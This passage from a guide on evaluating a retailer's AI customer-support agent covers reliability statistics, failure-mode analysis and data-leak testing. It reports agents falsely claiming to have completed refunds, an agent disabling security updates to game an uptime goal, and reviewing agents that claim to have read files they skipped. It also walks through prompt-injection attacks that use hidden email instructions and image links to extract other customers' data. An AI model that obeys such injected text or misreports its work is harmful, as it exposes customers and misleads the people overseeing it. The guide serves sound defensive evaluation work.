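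He is sceptical of products that claim to stop, say, 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can learn from each failure and send more emails at almost no cost.

Willison lists more than a dozen well-known products in which researchers found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel the data left through. These cases are evidence that the weakness is common, but not that criminals often exploit it. Neelou and colleagues observe that most confirmed real-world compromises have come through outside components and software packages, while most demonstrations of prompt injection leading to harmful actions come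 from laboratories and security testers.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. A malicious email could still get an agent with no access to private data to issue a wrongful refund, so the retailer needs its payment limits either way.

### The AI Risk Quadrant assessment

The AI Risk Quadrant (Neelou et al.), the broadest survey of the problem, scored 100 production agents in the second quarter of 2026 and found the trifecta in 98% of them. It also found that 83% of the credit it gave for defences had no public evidence behind it. Both figures are easy to misread.

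Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes how an automated series of AI systems collects public evidence about each agent, such as vendor documents and vulnerability reports, and calculates the scores. People review any results the system flags and approve the final set. Attack surface (A) measures how easily someone could compromise the agent, and blast radius (B) measures what a compromised agent could touch. This is a looser meaning of "blast radius" than the harm still possible after controls are enforced. A and B each run from 1 to 10, and defences (D) run from 0 to 15.

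The trifecta check has three yes-or-no conditions: the agent takes in content from people other than its operator, it can read private data, and it has a default channel for sending data outside. An agent that meets all three gets an attack surface score of at least 4.8, and partial defences don't lower that minimum. The retailer's agent would count among the 98% even if it could read only one customer's orders and reply only to her. The figure therefore shows how common the exposure is, but not how many agents an attacker could steal data from.

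The choice of agents probably raised the figure too. Adversa AI included only agents with at least two of four abilities (autonomous action, tool use, persistent memory and breaking a task into steps) and excluded products that only chat. The scores cover default settings, so a customer who turns on optional protections may have a safer agent than the survey suggests.

In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, the project's lead explained that independent verification meant evidence from public sources, not confidential vendor documents. A control that a vendor had tested well but privately would count as unverified, so the 83% doesn't mean that 83% of defences fail. Even so, a buyer who hasn't seen the private evidence has no more reason than the assessors to trust the control.

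The combined score can mislead a team that wants to limit harm, because adequately defended agents score higher when they have a larger blast radius. The formula is B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5), so when D is 7, the score equals the blast radius. At that level of defence, a narrow agent with a blast radius of 2 would score 2, which Adversa AI labels critical risk, while an agent with a blast radius of 8 would score 8 and count as minimal risk. This may suit a buyer looking for powerful products, but the retailer would do better to read the three separate scores.

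Neelou and colleagues call the assessment independent and vendor-neutral, but all three lead authors list an affiliation with Adversa AI, a security company. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* describes the assessment as built by the company with industry contributors. A security company benefits from alarming results, though publishing the full method lets others check the work. The project's home page, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, states that the assessment is neither a penetration test nor a substitute for a buyer's own evaluation.

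### Limiting replies and reads at the retailer

If the retailer's first design lets the model choose any order to look up and any recipient to email, a stranger could use hidden instructions to get another customer's address.

The obvious fix is to reply only to the address on the customer's account. The scaffold fills in that address, the model writes only the message, and the tool can't copy in anyone else. If a stranger forges a customer's address, the reply goes to the real customer.

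However, an attacker can put his own email address on record by buying a $6 tea strainer. He then emails about the strainer and hides an instruction in the message to look up 20 other orders and list the customers' names and addresses at the end of the reply. The agent sends the list to the email address on record, as the rule requires. A hundred such emails could expose the details of 2,000 customers.

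The retailer therefore also has to limit what the agent can read, by locking each case to one customer number so that the attacker can retrieve only his own orders. The same limit should apply to memory and to any documents that contain customer data.

Images and links can still get around both limits. An attacker who knows a victim's email address and order number could forge a message from her that contains hidden instructions. The agent would open her record and reply to her, but the instructions could make it include an image that sends her postcode to the attacker when she opens the reply. To prevent this, the email tool should remove images and allow links only to the retailer's website, provided the site doesn't redirect visitors to other addresses.

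After these changes, the agent would still meet all three conditions of the trifecta, but the only private data it could reach in a case would belong to the customer who gets the reply. Someone who has taken over the customer's mailbox could still receive that data, which is a good reason to leave full addresses out of replies.

### Testing with marker records

To check these limits, the evaluator can plant marker records, which are invented customers whose details contain text found nowhere else. The evaluator might create 20 such customers in a test copy of the systems and give every field its own marker. If "Quillfern Causeway" turns up somewhere, it can only have come from customer 7's delivery address. Other markers can go into the document folder, the agent's memory and its instructions.

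As in the refund tests, the evaluator starts with a control. Customer 7 asks about her own order, and her markers should appear in the trace.

Customer 8 then tries to get customer 7's data by asking for it outright, claiming to be her husband, and hiding instructions in a complaint. He should also make an innocent mistake, such as getting one digit of his order number wrong. If 1% of real customers made that mistake, and half of the wrong numbers belonged to other people's orders, the agent would face 50 such cases a month without any attacker.

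After each run, the evaluator searches the outgoing emails, tool parameters, memory and logs for customer 7's markers. Finding none isn't enough to pass, because the model may have reworded or encoded a marker in a way the search missed. The trace gives better evidence because it shows what data reached the model. If customer 7's address entered the model's context during customer 8's case, the read limit failed, even if the model left the address out of its reply. The evaluator should also request customer 7's order directly, using the agent's credential and customer 8's case number, to confirm that the request is refused without relying on the model.

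OpenAI recommends testing combinations of capabilities as well as each one alone. If the data map shows four sources and five channels the agent can send data through, there are 20 routes from a source to a channel, which is few enough to test them all.

The evaluator should search the logs separately for secrets. Neelou and colleagues warn that customer-facing agents can copy keys from a tool's settings into their output. The evaluator can put a fake key in those settings and a test card number in an email, run some cases and search the logs for both. The evaluator should make some of these cases fail, because an error message may contain the whole rejected request, including the credential. The evaluator should repeat the search after the retention period ends. If logs are kept for 30 days, test data logged on day 1 should be gone by day 32.

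### Evidence the evaluator should be able to show

For any marker customer, the evaluator should be able to identify every place on the data map that received her details, who can read them there, and when they will be deleted. The answers about the provider's storage will come from a contract and a settings page, so the evaluator should label them as promises that nobody at the retailer has tested.

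The evaluator should also be able to show a colleague that customer 7 can get her own order details and that customer 8 can't get hers. A trace should show that her data never reaches the model during his case. The same demonstration should cover memory and document search. For each outward channel, the evaluator should be able to name the rule that limits the destination and show a blocked attempt to break it. If the model can still choose both what to send and who receives it, the evaluator should assume that an attacker can obtain everything the agent can read.

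## Measuring how reliably the agent works

An agent that stays within its permissions and keeps each customer's data separate can still do its job badly. It might refuse a valid refund, pay the wrong amount, or promise a replacement that nobody has ordered. To find out how often this happens, the evaluator gives the agent test cases with known correct outcomes and counts how many it gets right. Suppose the support agent tries 200 cases once each and handles 180 correctly. Its success rate is 90%.

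That result doesn't show whether the agent would handle the same 180 cases correctly tomorrow. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran one configuration five times. The standard deviation of the overall score was less than one point on a 100-point scale. But of 32 individual tests, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and passed the other 16 only sometimes. A buyer who compared only the overall scores would have missed this inconsistency.

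*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks, five times each. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. A single run could have counted the other 12 as solved, even though the model sometimes failed them. On an identical set of 50 tasks, results varied between runs on 18% of tasks for a GPT model and 46% for Sonnet, so a team can't rely on a figure measured on a different agent.

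A vendor may offer to remove the variation by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next piece of text is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used this setting for every model that allowed it, and identical tasks still produced different results. The remaining variation comes from the hardware and the way providers run it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is processing. If two possible next words are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the run may then go differently.

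### Deciding what counts as a failure

Before testing the agent, the evaluator has to define success and failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a clear definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. It counts an unacceptable process as a failure even when the outcome is right, so a run fails if the support agent refunds the correct $64 without checking that the order belongs to the customer.

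Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks the information to decide and passes the case to a person. That seems right for an unclear complaint, but an agent that handed every case to a person would have a perfect record without deciding any of them. The retailer should count these handovers separately and mark in advance which test cases justify one.

To judge the outcome, the evaluator can copy the method of τ-bench, a simulated customer service test in which software compares the final state of the database with the expected one. At the retailer, the software would check the refund record and the emails sent. It wouldn't detect a skipped identity check, so a person or another program also has to read the traces.

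### Four dimensions of reliability

The most developed set of reliability measures comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They identified four recurring concerns in how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge equipment, and turned these into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it means for the retailer | What the metrics cover |
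|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same complaint gets the same result each time | Outcomes, types and order of actions, cost |
| Robustness | The agent still works when a tool fails or a customer words a request differently | Faults, changed data formats, paraphrases |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence shows which cases it probably got wrong | Calibration, discrimination, a combined score |
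| Safety | The agent seldom breaks rules, and does little harm when it does | Compliance, severity of harm |

"Safety" here covers only the harm an agent does while trying to do its job, and the study includes no attackers.

**Outcome consistency.** The evaluator runs each task several times and takes the share of successful runs, p. The task's score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Here are three of the retailer's test cases, with five runs each:

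| Test case | Successful runs | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked kettle | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Late parcel | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Item missing from a split delivery | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| All three | 10 of 15 | 67% accuracy | 0.57 consistency |

If the agent had failed the missing-item case in all five runs, accuracy would have dropped to 60% but consistency would have risen to 0.79. The consistency metric is meant to be separate from accuracy, which makes some sense. If the agent always gets missing-item complaints wrong, the retailer can send them all to an employee, but it can't do that when the errors affect different customers each day. Still, the consistency score can be misleading without the accuracy next to it, because an agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1.

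Using only a few runs also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a true 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2, because five results can't split evenly and are often lopsided by chance. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

The other consistency metrics compare the types of action the agent takes, their order, and the cost of each run. The order matters at the retailer if the agent sometimes emails "your refund is on its way" before it requests the refund. If the payment system then rejects the request, the customer has a written promise of a refund that the retailer hasn't issued.

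**Fault and prompt robustness.** Both metrics are ratios, capped at 1. Fault robustness is the agent's accuracy when tools fail divided by its accuracy when they all work, so an agent that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on requests reworded without changing their meaning, divided by its accuracy on the originals. For example, the cracked kettle complaint might become "hey kettle came broken, can i get my $64 back pls". An agent that handles only half of all cases with either wording still scores 1 for prompt robustness.

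**Calibration.** After each task, the agent states how confident it is that it succeeded. The evaluator groups the tasks by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its actual success rate. Suppose the agent states 90% confidence on 80 tasks and succeeds on 60 of them (75%), then states 60% confidence on another 20 and succeeds on 12 (60%). The gaps are 15 points and zero. Weighted by the number of tasks, the average gap is 12 points, so the calibration score is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

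A well-calibrated agent's confidence may still not show which cases it got wrong. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every case and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures. A separate metric, discrimination, compares every success with every failure and measures the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Random guessing scores about 0.5.

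**Compliance** is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the rules set in advance. If it breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 test cases, compliance is 0.99. The severity metric gives each violating case a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its worst violation. The combined safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity. Even if all ten violations were of the worst kind, the agent would still get a high score of 0.99, but at the retailer that would mean 100 severe cases a month. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure rare but serious harm.

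### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Every agent did every task five times. The group also wrote five paraphrases of each task, changed the format of the data, and injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a probability of 20%.

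Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. The agents tended to take similar types of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

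(An earlier preprint contained a mistake in the calculation of outcome consistency. The group's blog post about that version still gives scores of 30% to 75%, which a security team should not use.)

Paraphrasing affected some models much more than others. On τ-bench, most of the newest models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer service task has few valid sequences of tool calls, so a slight misreading does less damage than in an open-ended web search. This is mildly encouraging for the retailer, whose agent has only three tools. But another language model wrote the study's paraphrases, and real customers also contradict themselves, leave out order numbers and write about two orders at once.

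Most agents coped well with tool faults, but the test was easier than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about one fault in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent, which is about 2% of all tool calls. The retailer's own test should pass errors straight to the agent, including a timeout that arrives after the payment has gone through, since the agent might respond by paying again.

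Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. On τ-bench, however, every agent was still badly overconfident, and most agents' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This matters for the common plan of letting the agent handle the cases it is sure of and passing the rest to staff. The retailer can test this plan by counting the errors among the cases with the lowest confidence. If the agent makes 20 errors in 200 test cases, the 40 cases with the lowest confidence would contain about four of them by chance. If they contain only five or six, most errors would not reach staff.

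The newest models also broke far fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation for all models was an incorrect charge or refund. Such errors are the main way the support agent can do damage, so the retailer should use ordinary software to check each refund amount against the order.

These results are better evidence about agents in general than about any one product. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and they acknowledge that other scaffolds might behave quite differently. A language model judged the violations, and it can make mistakes. Running agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. With only 26 tasks, if an agent succeeds on 80% of them, its success rate on similar tasks is still uncertain by about 15 percentage points either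 way.

### At least one success, or success every time

Pass@k and pass^k can make the same agent look excellent or poor. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent run, its pass@8 is almost exactly 100%, but its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%.

Pass@k suits work in which somebody can try again and pick the good result, so it is the wrong figure for a vendor to quote for an agent that acts on its own. A programmer can generate eight versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that works. The retailer can't do this with refunds, because the agent pays the money on the first run. It needs pass^k, which here is the probability that eight customers who send the same complaint all get the right result.

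The evaluator can estimate both from the same runs. The agent succeeded in four of five runs of the late-parcel case. Those five runs form ten pairs, and both runs succeed in six of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Across the three cases in the earlier table, the agent succeeded at least once in every case (100%) but every time in only one (33%). Its accuracy of 67% lies between these two figures.

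The evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task and then take the average, because agents with the same overall success rate can have different pass^k scores. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of handling any kind of complaint correctly, while another always handles nine kinds correctly and always fails on the tenth. Both have a 90% success rate, but pass^8, averaged over the ten kinds of complaint, is 43% for the first agent and 90% for the second.

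Reporting the figures separately for each kind of decision also helps. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, compared pass@3 with pass^3 for tasks in which the right decision was to go ahead, divert or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic when it should have stopped and steadier when it should have gone ahead, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. For the retailer, an agent that is erratic when it should refuse a refund poses a different risk from one that is erratic when it should grant one, even if their averages match.

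### How far off the measured rate could be

The 200 test cases are a sample of the emails that customers will send, and another 200 would have given a slightly different success rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a success rate p from n independent cases, it is approximately

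p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 180 successes in 200 test cases, the interval is 90% plus or minus 4.2 points, or about 86% to 94%. At 10,000 cases a month, the agent might mishandle between 580 and 1,420 of them. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many test cases. The formula becomes unreliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%, where a method such as the Wilson interval, available in most statistics software, works better.

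The n in the formula has to be the number of independent cases, and repeated runs of one case don't count separately. Suppose the evaluator writes 40 test cases and runs each five times, for a total of 200 runs. If the agent always succeeds on 36 of the cases and always fails on the other four, the repeated runs add no information. The correct interval uses n = 40 and is 90% plus or minus 9.3 points, more than twice as wide as the interval for n = 200.

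Real agents fall between full repetition and full independence. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

(variance between tasks + variance within a task / N) / M

More runs shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. An evaluator who knew the agent's exact success rate on all 40 cases would still be uncertain about how it performs on other cases. Milletarì and Kundu add that no number of runs can correct an unrepresentative set of tasks, so a test set without angry or confused customers will give a precise success rate that doesn't account for them.

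In the Sonnet results from *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. If the retailer's cases split the same way, running each case five times instead of once would narrow the interval by only about 9%. Running five times as many cases once each would take the same number of runs and narrow it by 55%.

Repeated runs are still needed to measure consistency and pass^k. A reasonable compromise for the retailer is to run 200 different cases once, then choose 40 of them at random and run those four more times, for 360 runs in total. The first 200 runs give the success rate, and the 40 repeated cases give the consistency. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends further runs where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences, as they would with large refunds at the retailer.

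### NIST's statistical models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all questions of a similar kind. Evaluators often report one percentage without making clear which they mean. A retailer cares about generalized accuracy because its customers won't send exactly the emails in the test set. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider uncertainty intervals.

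Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. These models estimate the chance of success on each run from the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty. All runs of a question share one difficulty, so the method doesn't treat five runs of one question as five different questions. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, its accuracy estimates were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals.

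These models can also separate inconsistency between runs from differences in difficulty between questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, gives an example of two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One set contained word problems about simple tables, and the other contained questions about whether arguments were logically valid. The language models answered each table question more consistently from run to run than they answered each logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. An evaluator who saw that pattern at the retailer would look for the kinds of complaint the agent often fails on, but would not find any if results varied mostly between runs of the same case.

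The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed, and NIST's data came from questions and answers, not from agents using tools. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also uses this approach for repeated runs, with a separate term for each prompt in its statistical models. A team without a statistician can avoid the worst error by averaging the runs of each case first and then calculating the interval from those averages.

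### What 300 clean runs prove

An agent that makes none of the most serious errors in testing, such as paying a refund to the wrong person, may still make them after deployment. By the rule of three, if n independent runs produce no such errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, that upper limit is about 1%, or 100 cases a month at the retailer.

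If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make 300 clean runs even less likely, so 1% is about the highest plausible rate.

| Clean independent runs | Highest plausible rate | Cases a month at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 |

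The last row would take as many runs as the retailer has cases in three months. Testing alone can't show at a reasonable cost that a severe error is that rare, which is another reason to have the payment system enforce limits.

The rule also works only if the runs are independent. If the evaluator repeats 30 cases ten times each, and violations depend mainly on what the customer writes, the first row applies, not the second. The evaluator must also be able to notice a violation. If an automated judge catches only 80% of them, 300 runs without an alarm count as about 240, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%, or 125 cases a month.

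Vendors may offer a low incident count in place of test results. Pan and colleagues point out that a count can't be turned into a rate without a record of how much the system was used. Two wrongful refunds in a year would be an error rate of 0.4% if the agent handled 500 cases and 0.0004% if it handled 500,000. The buyer should ask for the number of cases, and also how anyone would have found out about a wrongful refund that the customer didn't report.

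### Whether more capable models will solve the problem

One could object that if models keep improving, they should become reliable without separate attention, and all this measurement will soon be unnecessary. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can accurately report complete confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that the argument holds for a perfectly accurate agent but say it has little practical value for any other. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in ways that matter to the buyer, as with the two 90% agents above, and an accurate agent can fail badly when customers change their wording. They also found that accuracy is rising faster than reliability.

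Some newer evidence favours the objection. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on diagnosing the causes of software failures, running two OpenAI models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each. The share of cases solved in at least one run was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. The stronger model's advantage was therefore mostly in consistency. The study covers only one kind of task, with three runs per model, and doesn't test paraphrases or rule violations. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that capability and consistency are largely unrelated.

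In *New Paper*, the blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of the Princeton group acknowledge that their metrics are partly subjective and that progress that is slow relative to accuracy need not be slow in absolute terms. They estimate that an agent acting alone in high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its errors stopped mattering, and they doubt that current agents are on course to reach that level. They expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last.

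At the retailer, 99.9% accuracy would mean 10 mishandled cases a month, few enough for staff to find and correct if customers complain. If 7% of cases were unstable, as with Sol, the result would depend on chance in 700 cases a month. The dispute about future models matters little to this decision. If more capable models do prove more reliable, the measurements will show it, and the retailer will have lost only the cost of some test runs.

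An agent can be less reliable if a person reviews its output. Rabanser and colleagues say this kind of review is why coding assistants are widely used even though they still make mistakes. If the support agent paid refunds without review and was right in 90% of cases, 1,000 customers a month would get the wrong result.

### Defending the result

An evaluator who reports a success rate should be able to show the written definition of failure, the list of test cases and the reason for thinking they resemble real emails. For any case, a colleague should be able to see how many times the agent ran it, how many runs succeeded and what the agent did in the worst one. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same research group, asks for this kind of detail in evaluation reports, including the variation on each task and the worst outcomes. It also says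 that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability.

The evaluator should set the pass marks before seeing any results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends this, and also recommends reporting each metric separately instead of combining them into one score. The retailer might require that the lower end of the interval for correct refund decisions be at least 95%. An agent with 97% correct in 200 cases would fail, because its interval starts at about 94%. The same 97% in 800 cases would pass. The evaluator also has to fix the number of cases in advance, because an evaluator who keeps adding cases until the agent passes will eventually approve a bad agent by luck.

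The evaluator should be able to explain each figure in cases per month to the person who approves the agent. A claim of "no wrongful refunds in testing" should include the number of independent cases tested and the highest rate of wrongful refunds consistent with that result. If the agent is supposed to hand difficult cases to staff, the evaluator should be able to show what share of its errors were in the cases it handed over. If a paraphrase or tool fault lowered the success rate, the evaluator should be able to use the traces to show what the agent did in the cases that failed.

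## Finding how the agent fails when nobody attacks it

The retailer can learn from a 90% success rate how often the agent will go wrong, but not what it will do in those cases. Even without an attacker, an ambiguous email, a slow payment system or an unlucky choice by the model can cause the agent to do serious damage.

### A working list of failure modes

Several research groups have sorted failed runs into types, and their lists overlap a good deal. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 traces and found agents that guessed instead of looking things up, or replaced a missing item with a plausible one. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which covers more than 3,600 failed runs, adds wrong parameters and agents that submit work despite explicit evidence that it is wrong. A security team can start with seven failure modes:

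| Failure mode | What might happen at the retailer | Sign in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | A customer asks for a replacement kettle and gets a refund | The first change to a record serves a request the email doesn't make |
| Wrong parameter | The agent refunds order 40718 instead of 40781 | A value in a tool call that matches nothing in the email or earlier results |
| Action beyond the task | The agent refunds the kettle and also an undamaged teapot | A change that nothing in the case called for |
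| Destructive shortcut | The agent finds two copies of an order and deletes one | A conflict or error, then a deletion or overwrite |
| Endless retry | The order look-up fails and the agent calls it 60 times | The same call with the same values, over and over |
| False report of completion | The agent promises a refund that it never paid | A claim in the last message with no successful tool call behind it |
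| Error passed between agents | A sorting agent wrongly labels a complaint "lost parcel", and the support agent pays | A fact from another agent that no tool result supports |

The deletion row assumes that the vendor's order tool has a function for removing duplicate orders, and the last row assumes that the retailer adds a second agent to sort incoming email.

The mix of failures depends on the model. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of multilingual agents, the smallest models most often failed by reaching the step limit, which accounted for 43% of failures in one of them. Stronger models most often failed by producing wrong output. Unwanted changes to other records remained common in all of them, so a retailer that buys a strong model can worry less about endless retries, but no less about actions beyond the task.

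A misread goal can be hard to spot because every step the agent takes may succeed. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. Uptime would be high, so measuring it alone would not reveal the problem.

False reports of completion matter more than their place in the table suggests, because they hide other failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations and found that the agents failed in 1,730 of them. In retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done the job at the end of 47% of the failures. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

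Advani also asked five language models to judge whether agents had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the agents' confident closing messages misled them. A simple program trained on word frequencies reached 0.83. The retailer can do better than both by comparing every promised refund with the payment records.

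The records also have to show the final effect. At the retailer, a record that the payment system accepted the request doesn't show that the customer received her $64. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reports 235 claims that overstated success, and in 56 of them the agent had treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole task had succeeded.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

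Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method from aerospace, car making and medical devices for working out how a system could fail and which failures to deal with first. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* resulted from an FMEA that the company's AI red team ran on current and expected agent designs.

The evaluator starts by listing the steps of an ordinary case: reading the email, looking up the order, deciding, paying the refund and replying. For each step, the evaluator asks how each of the seven failure modes could happen there. The evaluator can dismiss most of the 35 combinations in a sentence each.

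For each remaining failure, the evaluator writes down the effect and the cause. The evaluator should trace the effect all the way to a customer or the accounts. For example, the effect of a wrong order number might be that a stranger gets $64 and the customer gets nothing. The cause matters because it determines the remedy. A wrong order number might come from the customer's typing error, a look-up that returned several orders, or the model miscopying a digit.

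*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts four severity classes from a military safety standard and sets the level of human involvement for each. A catastrophic failure stops all automated processing. After a critical failure, a person must review the result before anyone relies on it. Staff check marginal failures by periodic sampling, and software handles negligible ones.

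The evaluator then estimates how often the failure will happen and how soon anyone would notice. In traditional FMEA, evaluators score severity, occurrence and detection separately and often multiply the scores. The product can give a nuisance and a disaster the same rank, so when the harm is mostly financial, an estimate of dollars lost per month is easier to defend.

The last step is to choose a control and estimate the harm again with that control in place. Part of the retailer's finished analysis might look like this:

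| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of the wrong amount | Two similar items in one order | $15 lost on average | Marginal | Payment system compares the amount with the item's price |
| Refund promised but not paid | The agent sends the email before the payment fails | Customer relies on a false promise | Critical | Scaffold holds the email until the payment succeeds |
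| Refund paid twice | The agent retries after a timeout | Up to $200 lost | Marginal | Payment system allows one refund per item |
| All open orders deleted | The agent calls the delete function with a blank order number | $50,000 in repairs and compensation | Catastrophic | Remove the delete function |

It makes sense to repair faulty connections between systems before measuring the agent's own errors. Boston and colleagues planted errors in the documents for an early version of an auditing system, but couldn't tell those runs from clean ones because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. They tested only one system, on synthetic documents, but the same thing could easily happen at the retailer. If the look-up tool returned outdated prices, every wrong refund would look like the model's mistake.

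### Reading a failed run backwards

To find the cause of a failure, the evaluator starts at the harmful action in the trace and works back. Suppose the agent refunds $46 for the $64 kettle. The refund request contains $46, and so does the model's summary of the case two steps earlier, but the look-up result before that shows $64. The model therefore introduced the error when it wrote the summary, and the correct price was in its context throughout.

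This pattern seems to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, but an agent acted on it in only seven of them. Some agents noticed they were stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

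The evaluator should therefore mark where the error entered, where contrary evidence appeared and where the harm occurred. A control can go anywhere before the harm. In the kettle example, ordinary software could compare the refund with the look-up result.

Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate the traces and don't report having people check its labels. In the 88 runs where people had already labeled the decisive mistake, the model's label was within one step of theirs 59% of the time, although the two labels don't measure quite the same thing. The tasks were question answering and programming in closed environments, so the study can't show how often such errors damage real systems.

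One failure had nothing to do with the agents' reasoning. The model provider's content filter stopped 26 of 58 runs from one collection, and in 25 of these the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the collection blamed an agent other than the one in charge for 21 of the 25. Evaluators need the scaffold's error messages as well as the model's text, or they will blame the model for a crash.

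Evaluators need to read successful runs too. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs a customer service benchmark had counted as successes. If the retailer's agent succeeds in 180 of 200 test cases, the evaluator might read all 20 failures and 30 randomly chosen successes. If the agent skips the ownership check in a tenth of its successes, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of those 30 runs will show it.

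A team short of time may want another agent to read the traces, but that agent may skip some without saying so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The team can check the reviewing agent's tool calls to see which traces it opened.

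### Injecting tool faults

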